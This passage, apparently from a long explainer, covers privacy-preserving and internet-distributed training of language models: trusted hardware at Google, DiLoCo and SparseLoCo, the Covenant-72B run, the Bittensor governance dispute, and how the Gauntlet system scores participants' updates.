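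Cryptographers have found ways to restore some checks. *Armadillo* (2025) lets the coordinator obtain a correct total even when participants try to disrupt the calculation. *SLVR* (2025) tests updates on participants' private data while keeping the updates hidden. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions another approach, borrowed from group testing in medicine, in which the coordinator examines participants in groups to narrow down the source of a problem. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) presents a protocol that proves the coordinator followed the agreed rule when excluding outlying updates.

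These tests must be fixed in advance, and passing one shows only that an update met that test's criteria. A rule against outliers may also exclude the hospital with unusual patients whose data the model most needs. More elaborate rules for limiting the harm from bad updates when combining them may not work with secure aggregation. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes their compatibility with existing methods as still unclear.

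A central developer can open the suspect records only because it holds every record in a form its staff can read. A careless employee or an intruder may be able to read them too. Bonawitz and colleagues recall the publication of a US Supreme Court nominee's video rental history without his consent, which led to a law that still limits how streaming services use customer data. The developer can keep the records for inspection and apply differential privacy to the model it releases, which protects people from the model's users but not from the developer.

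### Protected hardware and a public log

The most promising approach is to have a program examine the data without letting any person see it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's processor and memory. Unless the protection fails, neither the machine's operator nor other software on the machine can read what happens inside. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which code it is running, a process called attestation. The statement contains the code's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.

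This is the hardware behind Google's newer way of training Gboard models. The system, which Eichner and colleagues designed and Daly and colleagues extended to training, works as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program and records it in a public log, along with the software that will hold the decryption keys.
2. A phone checks the attestation for the key software, and checks that the log contains both entries.
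3. The phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the only programs that may process it.
4. The key software, which itself runs in protected hardware, releases keys only to those programs.
5. The training program reads the data, trains the model with differential privacy, and releases only the protected results.

The policy can also limit how many times a program may run. Otherwise Google could repeat the same noisy calculation 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the noise to a tenth. Inventing fake participants no longer exposes a real one, because the program applies differential privacy to everyone's data.

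The log lets outsiders see every program that any phone would accept, without having to examine phones one at a time. In Google's older system, a determined user could inspect the software on the phone but could not check what happened on the server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), by Google researchers, names this inability to check the server as a key unsolved problem.

Google first used the design to find new words that Gboard users type, according to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. Google then used it for the Recorder app on Pixel phones, where a language model inside the protected hardware answers questions such as whether a user seems frustrated. Google sees only combined answers with noise added, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Daly and colleagues expect that the system may need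 protected GPUs and faster communication between machines to train models much larger than Gboard's.

In principle, this arrangement eases the conflict considerably. A program that can read every record could reject malformed ones, compare users' contributions, and report only how many it had refused. But someone has to think of each check before the phones upload their data, because each phone ties its upload to a fixed list of programs. If the model behaves strangely, Google's engineers cannot open the records to find out why. They would have to publish a new program and collect new data. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues, after which nobody can repeat the training on the same data to investigate.

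The log provides better evidence of privacy than of the model's quality. While the program runs, Google can load unpublished settings and its own unpublished code for processing each user's data. An auditor can establish that these cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, but may have no way to tell whether they make the model worse for some group of users.

### What users still have to trust

Users must trust the chip makers AMD and Intel, whose hardware produces the attestations. Eichner and colleagues' design does not protect against several kinds of attack, including physical tampering with the machines, processor flaws, and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. They argue that a breach would require both a hardware failure and a dishonest or compromised operator to exploit it. This is an improvement on trusting the operator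 alone, although the operator is also the party best placed to exploit a flaw.

The phone is a weaker point because users rely on an ordinary app to make the checks, as few phones have comparable protected hardware available. Google publishes the relevant source code, but an outsider may not be able to confirm that the installed app matches it.

A log also works only if people read it. Google uses one run by an independent non-profit, which is better than running its own. But according to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a dishonest log operator could show different histories to different readers, and catching this requires independent witnesses or outside readers who compare what they see. Someone must also study and understand the published code. Eichner and colleagues' design lets phones require an independent auditor's approval as well as Google's, but Google's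 production system did not use that option as of their March 2025 revision.

Google does not want to rely on the hardware alone. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so their system for collecting statistics runs a new form of secure aggregation inside the protected hardware. Each phone sends a single message, so it does not need to stay online. Google plans to use the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety tools work. If the hardware fails, an attacker still cannot see any individual's data, because the server never decrypts it. But this also prevents the program inside the hardware from examining individual contributions, which it could have done if the hardware were the only protection.

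## Training one large model over the internet

A group without a large data centre can train a language model by pooling machines over ordinary internet connections. The main obstacle is that the internet is far too slow for machines to exchange gradients at every step, as they do in a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange of full gradients would take about eight days, so the run's roughly 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

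Participants can cut the traffic by exchanging updates less often and by sending less each time. The two savings multiply, so a hundredfold reduction in each would cut total traffic ten-thousandfold. Much of the research since 2023 has tested how far developers can take these reductions before the model gets noticeably worse.

### Training locally between exchanges

Local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD) is the older way for machines to communicate less often. As in federated averaging, each machine takes several training steps on its own data before the machines average their weights. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that most earlier studies had machines communicate at least once every 20 steps, which is still too often for slow connections.

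In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), participants train separately for about 500 steps between exchanges. At the end of each round, each participant subtracts its final weights from its starting weights to get its update. The system averages the updates, uses the average as a gradient to take one further step, and sends out the new weights.

That further step is the main difference from federated averaging. Suppose a weight starts the round at 2.0, and two participants finish with 1.6 and 1.8. Their updates lower it by 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.3, so federated averaging would set the weight to 1.7. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight fell by 0.2 in the previous round and half of that carries over, the weight now falls by 0.3 plus 0.1, to 1.6. DiLoCo uses a variant called Nesterov momentum, with slightly different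 arithmetic. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly by comparison.

In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight groups of machines trained a model with 150 million weights on web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, while ordinary training with an exchange at every step reached 15.30 with the same time, data and computation. A single group that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but needed eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher when the groups exchanged every 1,000 steps than when they exchanged every 50.

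The models in these experiments were tiny, with at most 400 million weights. Each new participant also brought extra data and computation, which masked the loss of efficiency from adding participants. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a fixed amount of computation among eight participants instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of it. If every further eightfold increase has the same proportional effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This extrapolates far beyond the small experiments, but it suggests that a few large participants are more efficient than many small ones.

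Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that DiLoCo works between real sites by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. At its peak, the run had about 14 participants with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. Participants took 100 training steps between exchanges and sent each number with 8 bits instead of the usual 32. According to Lidin and colleagues, a round had about 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the GPUs were training about 82% of the time.

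### Sending less each time

In DiLoCo, the machines still send the whole update at once and wait while it moves. The method in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. If there are 24 fragments and each is exchanged every 24 steps, one fragment moves at every step and the connection never carries the full update at once. Machines also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that this makes little difference to the model if the delay is short. Streaming DiLoCo also cut each number sent to 4 bits, half as many as INTELLECT-1 used.

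SparseLoCo, the method used to train Covenant-72B, leaves out most of the numbers. Lidin and colleagues divided the model's weights into blocks of 4,096, and each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, just enough to number 4,096 places.

| | Calculation | Bits per block |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 4,096 × 32 | 131,072 |
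| Compressed update | 64 × (2 + 12) | 896 |
| Reduction | 131,072 ÷ 896 | about 146 times |

For a model with 72.7 billion weights, a full update is 291 GB and a compressed one is 2 GB. At 100 megabits per second, compression cuts the upload time from 6.5 hours to under three minutes. Participants also took 30 local steps between exchanges, so they uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent a full gradient at every step.

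Most of the remaining data encodes positions rather than values. A more efficient code could in theory describe each position in about 7.4 bits, but the team found the encoding too slow.

This method leaves out more than 98% of the changes in each round, so a weight that needs many small changes might never move. SparseLoCo therefore has each participant keep a running total of the changes it has not yet sent. Suppose a weight changes by 0.3 in every round, and only changes above about 0.6 are in the top 64. Covenant-72B's settings keep 95% of the unsent total from one round to the next. The total is 0.3 after the first round, 0.585 after the second and 0.856 after the third. The participant then sends the 0.856, which is slightly less than the full change of 0.9.

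### Training without waiting for slow machines

In all these methods, one slow or broken participant can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence by letting groups of machines, called learners, train at their own pace. A central program, the syncer, combines whatever has arrived, giving more influence to learners that have processed more text. A learner that has been offline receives the current weights from another learner and rejoins.

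However, the model can perform worse if the syncer goes ahead too early. The team tested this with a small model on two types of Google chip that ran at different speeds. The average score on image tasks was 25.7 when the syncer waited for only one learner to report, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight. Adding a short grace period for the other learners raised the score to 37.0, and the learners were still never idle.

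The benefit grows with the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In the team's simulation, conventional training that can drop failed machines and continue was doing useful work 58% of the time. Training with eight independent learners raised this to 88%, and the resulting models had almost the same average scores on text tasks (69.8 against 69.7). The team simulated these failures on far fewer real chips, and the largest model it tested had 9 billion weights.

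Decoupled training also makes a run harder to reproduce, because the result depends on which updates arrive first. Google's system therefore logs the order of events so that engineers can replay a run exactly. A company that controls every machine can keep such a log fairly easily, but in a network of strangers, someone would have to collect the records and verify them.

### Dividing the model or the work

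In DiLoCo and its successors, each participant needs enough memory for the whole model. A model with 72.7 billion weights takes up about 145 GB even at 16 bits per weight, and training requires storing extra numbers as well, so consumer graphics cards don't have enough memory.

The alternative is to split the model's layers between participants, who pass along intermediate results instead of exchanging full updates. This becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the data participants pass on but roughly quadruples the computation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Pluralis splits its models this way and, according to Epoch AI, compresses the intermediate results by up to 100 times. It has used this approach to train a model with 8 billion weights.

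A more radical version gives each part of the model its own training objective, so participants do not have to pass error signals back through the whole chain. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe such a system, which their company, Spheroid Labs, is developing. In a run on a single GPU, it reached a perplexity of 3.89 per character-sized unit on a small text-prediction task, compared with about 3.74 for the same kind of network trained in the ordinary way. In simulations of slow networks, the model was nearly as good as with perfect participation when 86% of updates arrived in time, and clearly worse when only 22% did. These are a company's early tests and provide little evidence about large models.

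As in the Pluralis run, the limit on copying applies mainly to the contributors: BlockTrain's coordinator assembles the complete model to evaluate it.

Some stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training, the model attempts many problems and a program scores the attempts. Most of the machines only generate attempts, and they can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way, using attempts from more than 800 machines or groups of machines. But it trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

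### The Covenant-72B run

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative training run yet over the internet. Participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all from web pages. By the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token, the run used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about eight times as many as INTELLECT-1.

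Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs could join, which ruled out home computers. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and a scoring system called Gauntlet accepted updates from about 17, up to a limit of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

The run depended on storage at Cloudflare, an American internet company, where participants uploaded their updates and downloaded the accepted ones. The project team also changed the training plan during the run. It lengthened one phase because there were too few participants, and later reduced the size of the shared step when progress stalled. Such changes are not unusual in a large training run, but a group with no central team would need another way to decide on them.

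The GPUs were reportedly training about 94.5% of the time, with each round made up of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication. The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. Lidin and colleagues assumed upload speeds of no more than 110 megabits per second, at which a 2 GB update would take about 145 seconds to upload. In a full round, each participant would also have to download updates from 19 others, about 38 GB, which would take around ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. Downloads grow with the number of participants, so a network of hundreds would need a different way of combining updates.

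The team compared Covenant-72B with two other models trained over the internet and two trained in data centres. Consilience was developed by Nous Research, K2 is an openly documented model from the LLM360 project, and LLaMA-2-70B is a Meta model from 2023. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet, approved participants | Internet, approved participants | Internet, open to anyone | Data centre | Data centre |
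| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
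| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scores well above the earlier models trained over the internet. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Consilience does no better than chance and INTELLECT-1 does only a little better. Covenant-72B's results against the data-centre models are mixed. It beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It also used less computation than either. The same rule of thumb gives about 5.5×10^23 FLOP for K2 and about 8.4×10^23 for LLaMA-2-70B.

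These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they are "not fully controlled", because the models differ in their data, training methods, amount of text, and how they split text into tokens. Covenant-72B was trained on newer datasets than LLaMA-2-70B, and its last phase included training to follow instructions. Either difference could mask a loss in performance from compressed updates. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data in a data centre. The team reports some small experiments of this kind, in which its method improved scores on ARC and MMLU, but a full-size repeat would be expensive.

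Some independent evidence suggests that the loss is modest. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about as well on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computation to train.

Covenant-72B was still far behind the best models of its day. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that it used perhaps 160 chips, while leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. He thinks that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, and that the technology is important to track.

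### One developer with several sites

Training across sites is easier for a company with several data centres, because it can pay for fast private connections and trusts its own machines. It may not need DiLoCo. Google's Gemini 2.5 run, which kept all copies of the model in step, used buildings near one another, according to Epoch AI's earlier article on multi-site training. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the same approach on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

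The main reason to use several sites is electricity. If past trends continue, the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, Shilov (2026) reported in November that Google and the network suppliers Cisco and Marvell were working on connections between regions for such clusters.

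Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run in which a company builds data centres beside 23 existing American gas power plants and links them with 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights, and all the sites exchange full gradients after every step. Each step takes about five seconds, and the exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second to add no more than five days to a 100-day run.

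Distance is a minor problem, because a signal in fibre travels 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds and would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth is a bigger problem, because each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, since several sites require more permits and have more things that can fail.

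Core Automation's November 2026 run used two clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. At the same signal speed, a message takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far one way. This delay would barely slow a run that exchanges updates every few hundred steps. Model size and the frequency of exchanges are therefore better indicators of a run's difficulty than the distance between its sites.

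### How large internet runs could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for the largest training runs overall. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the run for xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculated that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap much, since Epoch AI's figures imply an estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, about 1,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

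Recent growth also looks slower than the long-run average. Computation rose eightfold between INTELLECT-1, reported in December 2024, and Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026. That is roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but a growth rate measured from the very small projects of 2020 probably overstates how quickly large ones can grow.

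Epoch AI expects gathering enough chips to be a harder problem for internet training than slow connections. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods of reducing traffic, and developers could combine several more. There are enough chips in principle, since the largest data centres each hold less than 2% of the world's AI computing power and some of the rest is idle at any given time. But a network's organisers have to persuade the owners to contribute them.

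Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how much computing power a network might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43×10^18 operations per second. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar in size to the runs behind GPT-4 and Llama 3. Bitcoin's network, whose operators earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would pay for a data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP.

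From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times. The lower figure seems generous for Covenant's network, because folding@home's peak was only about 2.7 times the speed Epoch AI gives for Covenant's. Both comparisons also involve work that is easier to share, because a folding@home volunteer or a Bitcoin miner can work on a separate task without waiting for the others. Bitcoin-mining machines cannot train language models either. The Bitcoin figure is best read as a sign of how much people will invest when a network pays them, a level of investment that volunteer projects have not matched.

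Epoch AI thinks that training a frontier-scale model over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that independent networks are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade. Large companies could afford to do it but have little reason to, because their own data centres are more efficient. Epoch AI still expects internet-trained models to follow not too far behind the best models as chips and training methods improve.

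## Who decides in a network that anyone may join

Training over the internet takes more computation than training in a data centre, and so far it has produced weaker models. The main reason to do it anyway is to spread control. A few companies now decide which advanced models exist, how they behave and who may use them. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI services that American companies call from their own live software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for a developer of open models, which would gain from a less concentrated market. Still, a customer that loses access to one of these providers has few comparable alternatives, and one company's bad decision can affect very many people at once.

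### The case for spreading control

In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), a report for the Decentralization Research Center, Vance-Law and Bligen draw on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives, and on nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They conclude that AI's development need not end in concentration, and that the alternatives do not depend on matching the most capable models. They find working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, which remain concentrated. A clinic may do well with a weaker model that it controls, but the exception is large because decisions about the most powerful models stay with the few companies able to train them.

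Control over the use of AI can be spread without distributed training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. Anyone can now run or adapt that model. However, the developer of an open model still chooses what to build and whether to publish the next one. Training over the internet could in principle spread those choices too.

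Competition might also reduce concentration. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that the structure of the AI market is not settled and describes four ways it could develop. In one, training costs fall sharply and more companies catch up with the leaders. In another, each generation of models needs more chips, data and money than the last, and only the largest technology companies can compete. The case for pooled training is stronger in the second of these, but independent networks would also find it hardest to keep up there.

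### What Covenant-72B's participants did not decide

Covenant-72B is a good test of the argument because its developers chose the most open kind of run. Lidin and colleagues describe it as "fully democratized, non-whitelisted participation". Even so, several important decisions stayed with a few people or companies:

- A validator chose which updates counted.
- All updates passed through one company, Cloudflare, although participants used their own storage accounts there.
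- The project team changed the learning-rate schedule during the run.
- The final instruction tuning, which turned the model into a chat assistant, took place offline. It used about 14.8 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the text in the main run, but it had a large effect on how the model responds to users.

The team also chose the training data and the model's design. Participants mainly decided whether to contribute computing power, and how much. Unlike customers of a closed developer, each participant held the full weights and could leave with a copy.

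### The network underneath

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, depended on a network it did not control. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, started Bittensor in 2019 to adapt the mechanics of Bitcoin to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Computer owners, called miners, compete to do AI work in return for tokens. The network hosts up to 128 projects, called subnets, each with its own token in addition to the network's main token, TAO. Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar, which trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, which handled computing power; and Grail, which worked on later stages of training.

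Bittensor divides newly issued TAO among the subnets. In April 2026, a subnet's share depended on how much TAO investors had recently moved into or out of it, as Gaspar explains in *State of Bittensor*. A large investor with no special authority could therefore reduce a subnet's share by selling that subnet's tokens. Gaspar works for a crypto broker and owns a data company that would benefit from interest in Bittensor.

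Changing the network's software requires special authority. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a group called the Triumvirate holds three Opentensor Foundation keys that control upgrades and other privileged operations. As of mid-2026, nobody else had a binding vote on those operations.

### The April 2026 dispute

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied the next day, and The Block reported his answers in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The table separates the claims from what other evidence supports.

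| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What other evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant's subnets | He has no ability to do so. He sold some of his tokens in them, which affected payments as any sale would | Sales could reduce payments under the rules then in force. No evidence of a direct suspension has emerged |
| He removed the team's power to moderate its channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, and left his moderator role in place | Steeves admits a temporary restriction. The two disagree about the reason |
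| He deprecated the subnets' infrastructure (declared it obsolete) on his own authority | He was "not even sure" what this meant | Unresolved |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Steeves admits selling. His motive is unproven |
| He controls the Triumvirate | He did not address this in his reply | Three foundation keys control upgrades. Who directs their holders is not established |

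Steeves's denial about payments is plausible, because under the published rules his sales could have had an effect without any special power. His stated reason for selling is less convincing. He said that Covenant's subnets were not running and were "burning" (destroying) nearly all the tokens meant for miners. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* had reported the burning at Templar before the dispute. But a week after Dare's announcement, by Gaspar's count, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of their miners' tokens, so Covenant's subnets were not unusual in doing this.

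The denial also leaves out the upgrade keys. Whoever controls them can change the payment rules for every subnet, as when an upgrade in July 2026 ended payments to idle subnets. Steeves may have been unable to suspend Covenant's payments himself even though a small group could rewrite the rules. Gaspar writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations, which is too strong a word for denials. Dare's central charge is also unproven. According to BSCN, a crypto news site, Steeves had resigned as head of the Opentensor Foundation in February, although he indicated that day-to-day development would continue as before.

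Dare also had considerable power. Within hours of the announcement, he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO (roughly $10 million), according to transaction records described in TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. Gaspar reports that the subnets' token prices fell by as much as 40% almost instantly. The sale hurt miners and investors who had no part in the quarrel, but it does not settle whether Dare's complaints were true. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes how several operators of other subnets publicly defended Steeves. Their support is weak evidence, since their businesses depend on the network and at least one said it existed because of Steeves's help.

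### What became of the subnets

Covenant AI could take its research when it left, but not the subnets' places in the network. Steeves rebuilt Templar within days under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. He said he had written Templar's original mechanism, and he and Dare both co-wrote the earlier paper on its scoring system. Dare still held the subnet's owner key, so Steeves told people not to buy its token until the problem was resolved. Less information is available about Basilica and Grail, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that community miners restarted the subnets.

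Teutonic gave miners more freedom than Templar had. They could try to improve the current best model with any data, hardware or training method, and a new version replaced it only if it predicted the test text better by a set margin. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 such attempts between June and August 2026, of which 203 succeeded. The best model has 8.6 billion weights and scored higher on average than Covenant-72B across 11 benchmarks.

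However, the choice of test text still determined what counted as an improvement. The mixture of 12 datasets changed during the competition. The model's documentation names none of the datasets and records no safety training. Teutonic's miners each chose their own data, which made the resulting model harder to inspect than Covenant's, whose team had named its main data source. Steeves, the network's co-founder, is the first author of the technical report, so he remained closely involved after Covenant AI left.

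The dispute also led to new rules on who owns a subnet. Since an upgrade in July 2026, an investor can take over an established subnet by locking up enough of its tokens for long enough (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). A later accounting change made takeovers cheaper, so in August the network raised the threshold for a single account to 18%, according to Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026). Validators can still refuse to cooperate with a new owner, who would then have a key but no working subnet, according to TAO Daily.

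The new rules make it harder for an owner to sell everything and leave without warning. But they give the decision to people who can afford to lock up tokens, and those people may not be the ones doing the training. The reform also depended on central authority. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May that enabling takeovers would require a further privileged transaction.

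Control over network upgrades has changed less. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would require two of the three Triumvirate members to approve a proposal. A group of up to 32 leading validators and subnet owners could then cancel it if at least 51% of them objected. With all 32 seats filled, 17 members would have to object within two days at most, or the proposal would take effect automatically. Miners would have no seats of their own. Gaspar reports a goal of fully decentralised governance by the end of 2026, but Bittensor's *Releases* lists no upgrade through October that put the plan into effect.

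### A checklist of control points

The word "decentralised" can describe one part of a network while a few people control the others. An overseer can check seven control points to find out who has power over a shared training run.

| Control point | Who held it for Covenant-72B | How it could support oversight | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The project team for the training software; the Triumvirate for the network | Reviewers can examine changes before they take effect | Change the rules to favour an insider |
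| Membership | The project team set the hardware requirement; the network registered accounts | Identify participants and exclude saboteurs | Exclude rivals or critics |
| Scoring | The validator, using rules the project team had helped to design | Reject bad updates and record the reasons | Favour some participants' updates |
| Payment | The network's formula, which responded to investors' trades | Withhold rewards from cheats | Put financial pressure on a project |
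| Storage | Cloudflare, through participants' accounts | Preserve updates as evidence | Block access or delete records |
| Checkpoints | The project team; participants also held current weights | Test earlier versions and return to one if needed | Hide a bad result or keep a better version private |
| Release | The project team | Test the model and set conditions before publication | Publish without adequate tests, or withhold the model for private gain |

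A validator that can reject a saboteur's update can also reject a competitor's, and a team that can delay publication for safety tests can also delay it to keep the model to itself. Removing these powers would prevent the abuse but would also remove a way to fix problems. Better protections include advance notice of rule changes, records that outsiders can check, and a way to appeal. Giving the control points to different holders also helps, as long as it is clear who is responsible for each.

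An overseer needs to examine more than formal permissions. By his own account, Steeves had no special ability to cut Covenant's payments, but he held enough of its subnets' tokens for his sales to matter. An overseer who checked only a list of administrator accounts would have missed that influence.

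## Checking that participants did the work they report

An open training network pays participants for work that nobody observes. The coordinator receives an update, but the participant might have copied it, trained on less data than it reported, used the wrong data, or made up the numbers. Epoch AI lists trust as one of the three main extra difficulties of training over the internet, but does not expect the problem to stop such runs from growing.

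A developer with its own data centre can monitor its machines, and its staff have little to gain from faking a training step. Sabotage is still possible. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an intern's attack on language-model training at ByteDance, which caused a large loss.

### Scoring updates with Gauntlet

Gauntlet, the scoring system used for Covenant-72B, rates an update mainly by whether it improves the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this leaves participants free to improve on the standard method, for example by processing extra data. A rule requiring identical calculations would exclude such improvements.

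In each round, the validator tests a random selection of participants:

1. It measures the model's loss on a small random sample of training text, applies one participant's update at reduced strength, and measures the loss again. The fall in loss is the participant's score.
2. It repeats the test on text that the system had assigned to that participant. The update should help more with this text, because the participant was supposed to train on it.
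3. It ranks the tested participants by their scores on the random text and adjusts each one's long-term rating, much as a chess federation does after a tournament.
4. It multiplies the rating by a running average of the results from step 2. The participants with the highest totals have their updates accepted, and payment also depends on the total.

Suppose an update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.496 on random text and from 2.500 to 2.494 on the assigned text. The improvement is larger on the assigned text, so the participant gets +1 for that round. A participant that copied other participants' updates would get +1 and −1 about equally often, because those updates would have no special connection to its own assigned text. Its running average and its total would both stay near zero. Copying is a risk because participants post their updates where everyone else can read them before the round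 closes.

The long-term rating is needed because a participant's score can change a lot between rounds even if the participant's behaviour doesn't. Rankings within a round are more consistent. In Gauntlet's first large run, validators could test only five participants per round, but the system accepted updates from 15.

The validator also quickly checks a larger group for whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model is up to date. For the last check, participants send a small sample of their weights, and the validator uses it to estimate how many steps their copy is from its own. A gap of more than three steps is a failure. Each failure cuts the participant's running average by a quarter, so four in a row leave it at about 32% of its earlier value.

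Without a limit on size, one huge update could dominate the average. The first run rescaled all updates to the same size. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled them relative to the median size, because a single extreme update has little effect on the median. For example, three updates with sizes of 9, 10 and 1,000 have a median of 10 but a mean of about 340.

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. During the first half, its loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the standard amount of data per participant. This suggests that the payments encouraged people to do extra work, though the team could not measure how much data anyone had processed. In a simulation with three participants, the one that trained on twice the usual data received a higher rating, while the rating of the one that was three rounds behind fell.

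These results are stronger evidence about effort and faults than about determined cheating. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour and that one bad update can get through before the sender's rating falls. The number of rejected updates in the Covenant-72B run does not measure cheating, because the run accepted at most 20 updates per round and an honest participant could fail a check because of a slow connection. Participants also have to trust the validator. In the first version, the validator with the most tokens staked decided whose updates everyone used.

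### Why honest results differ

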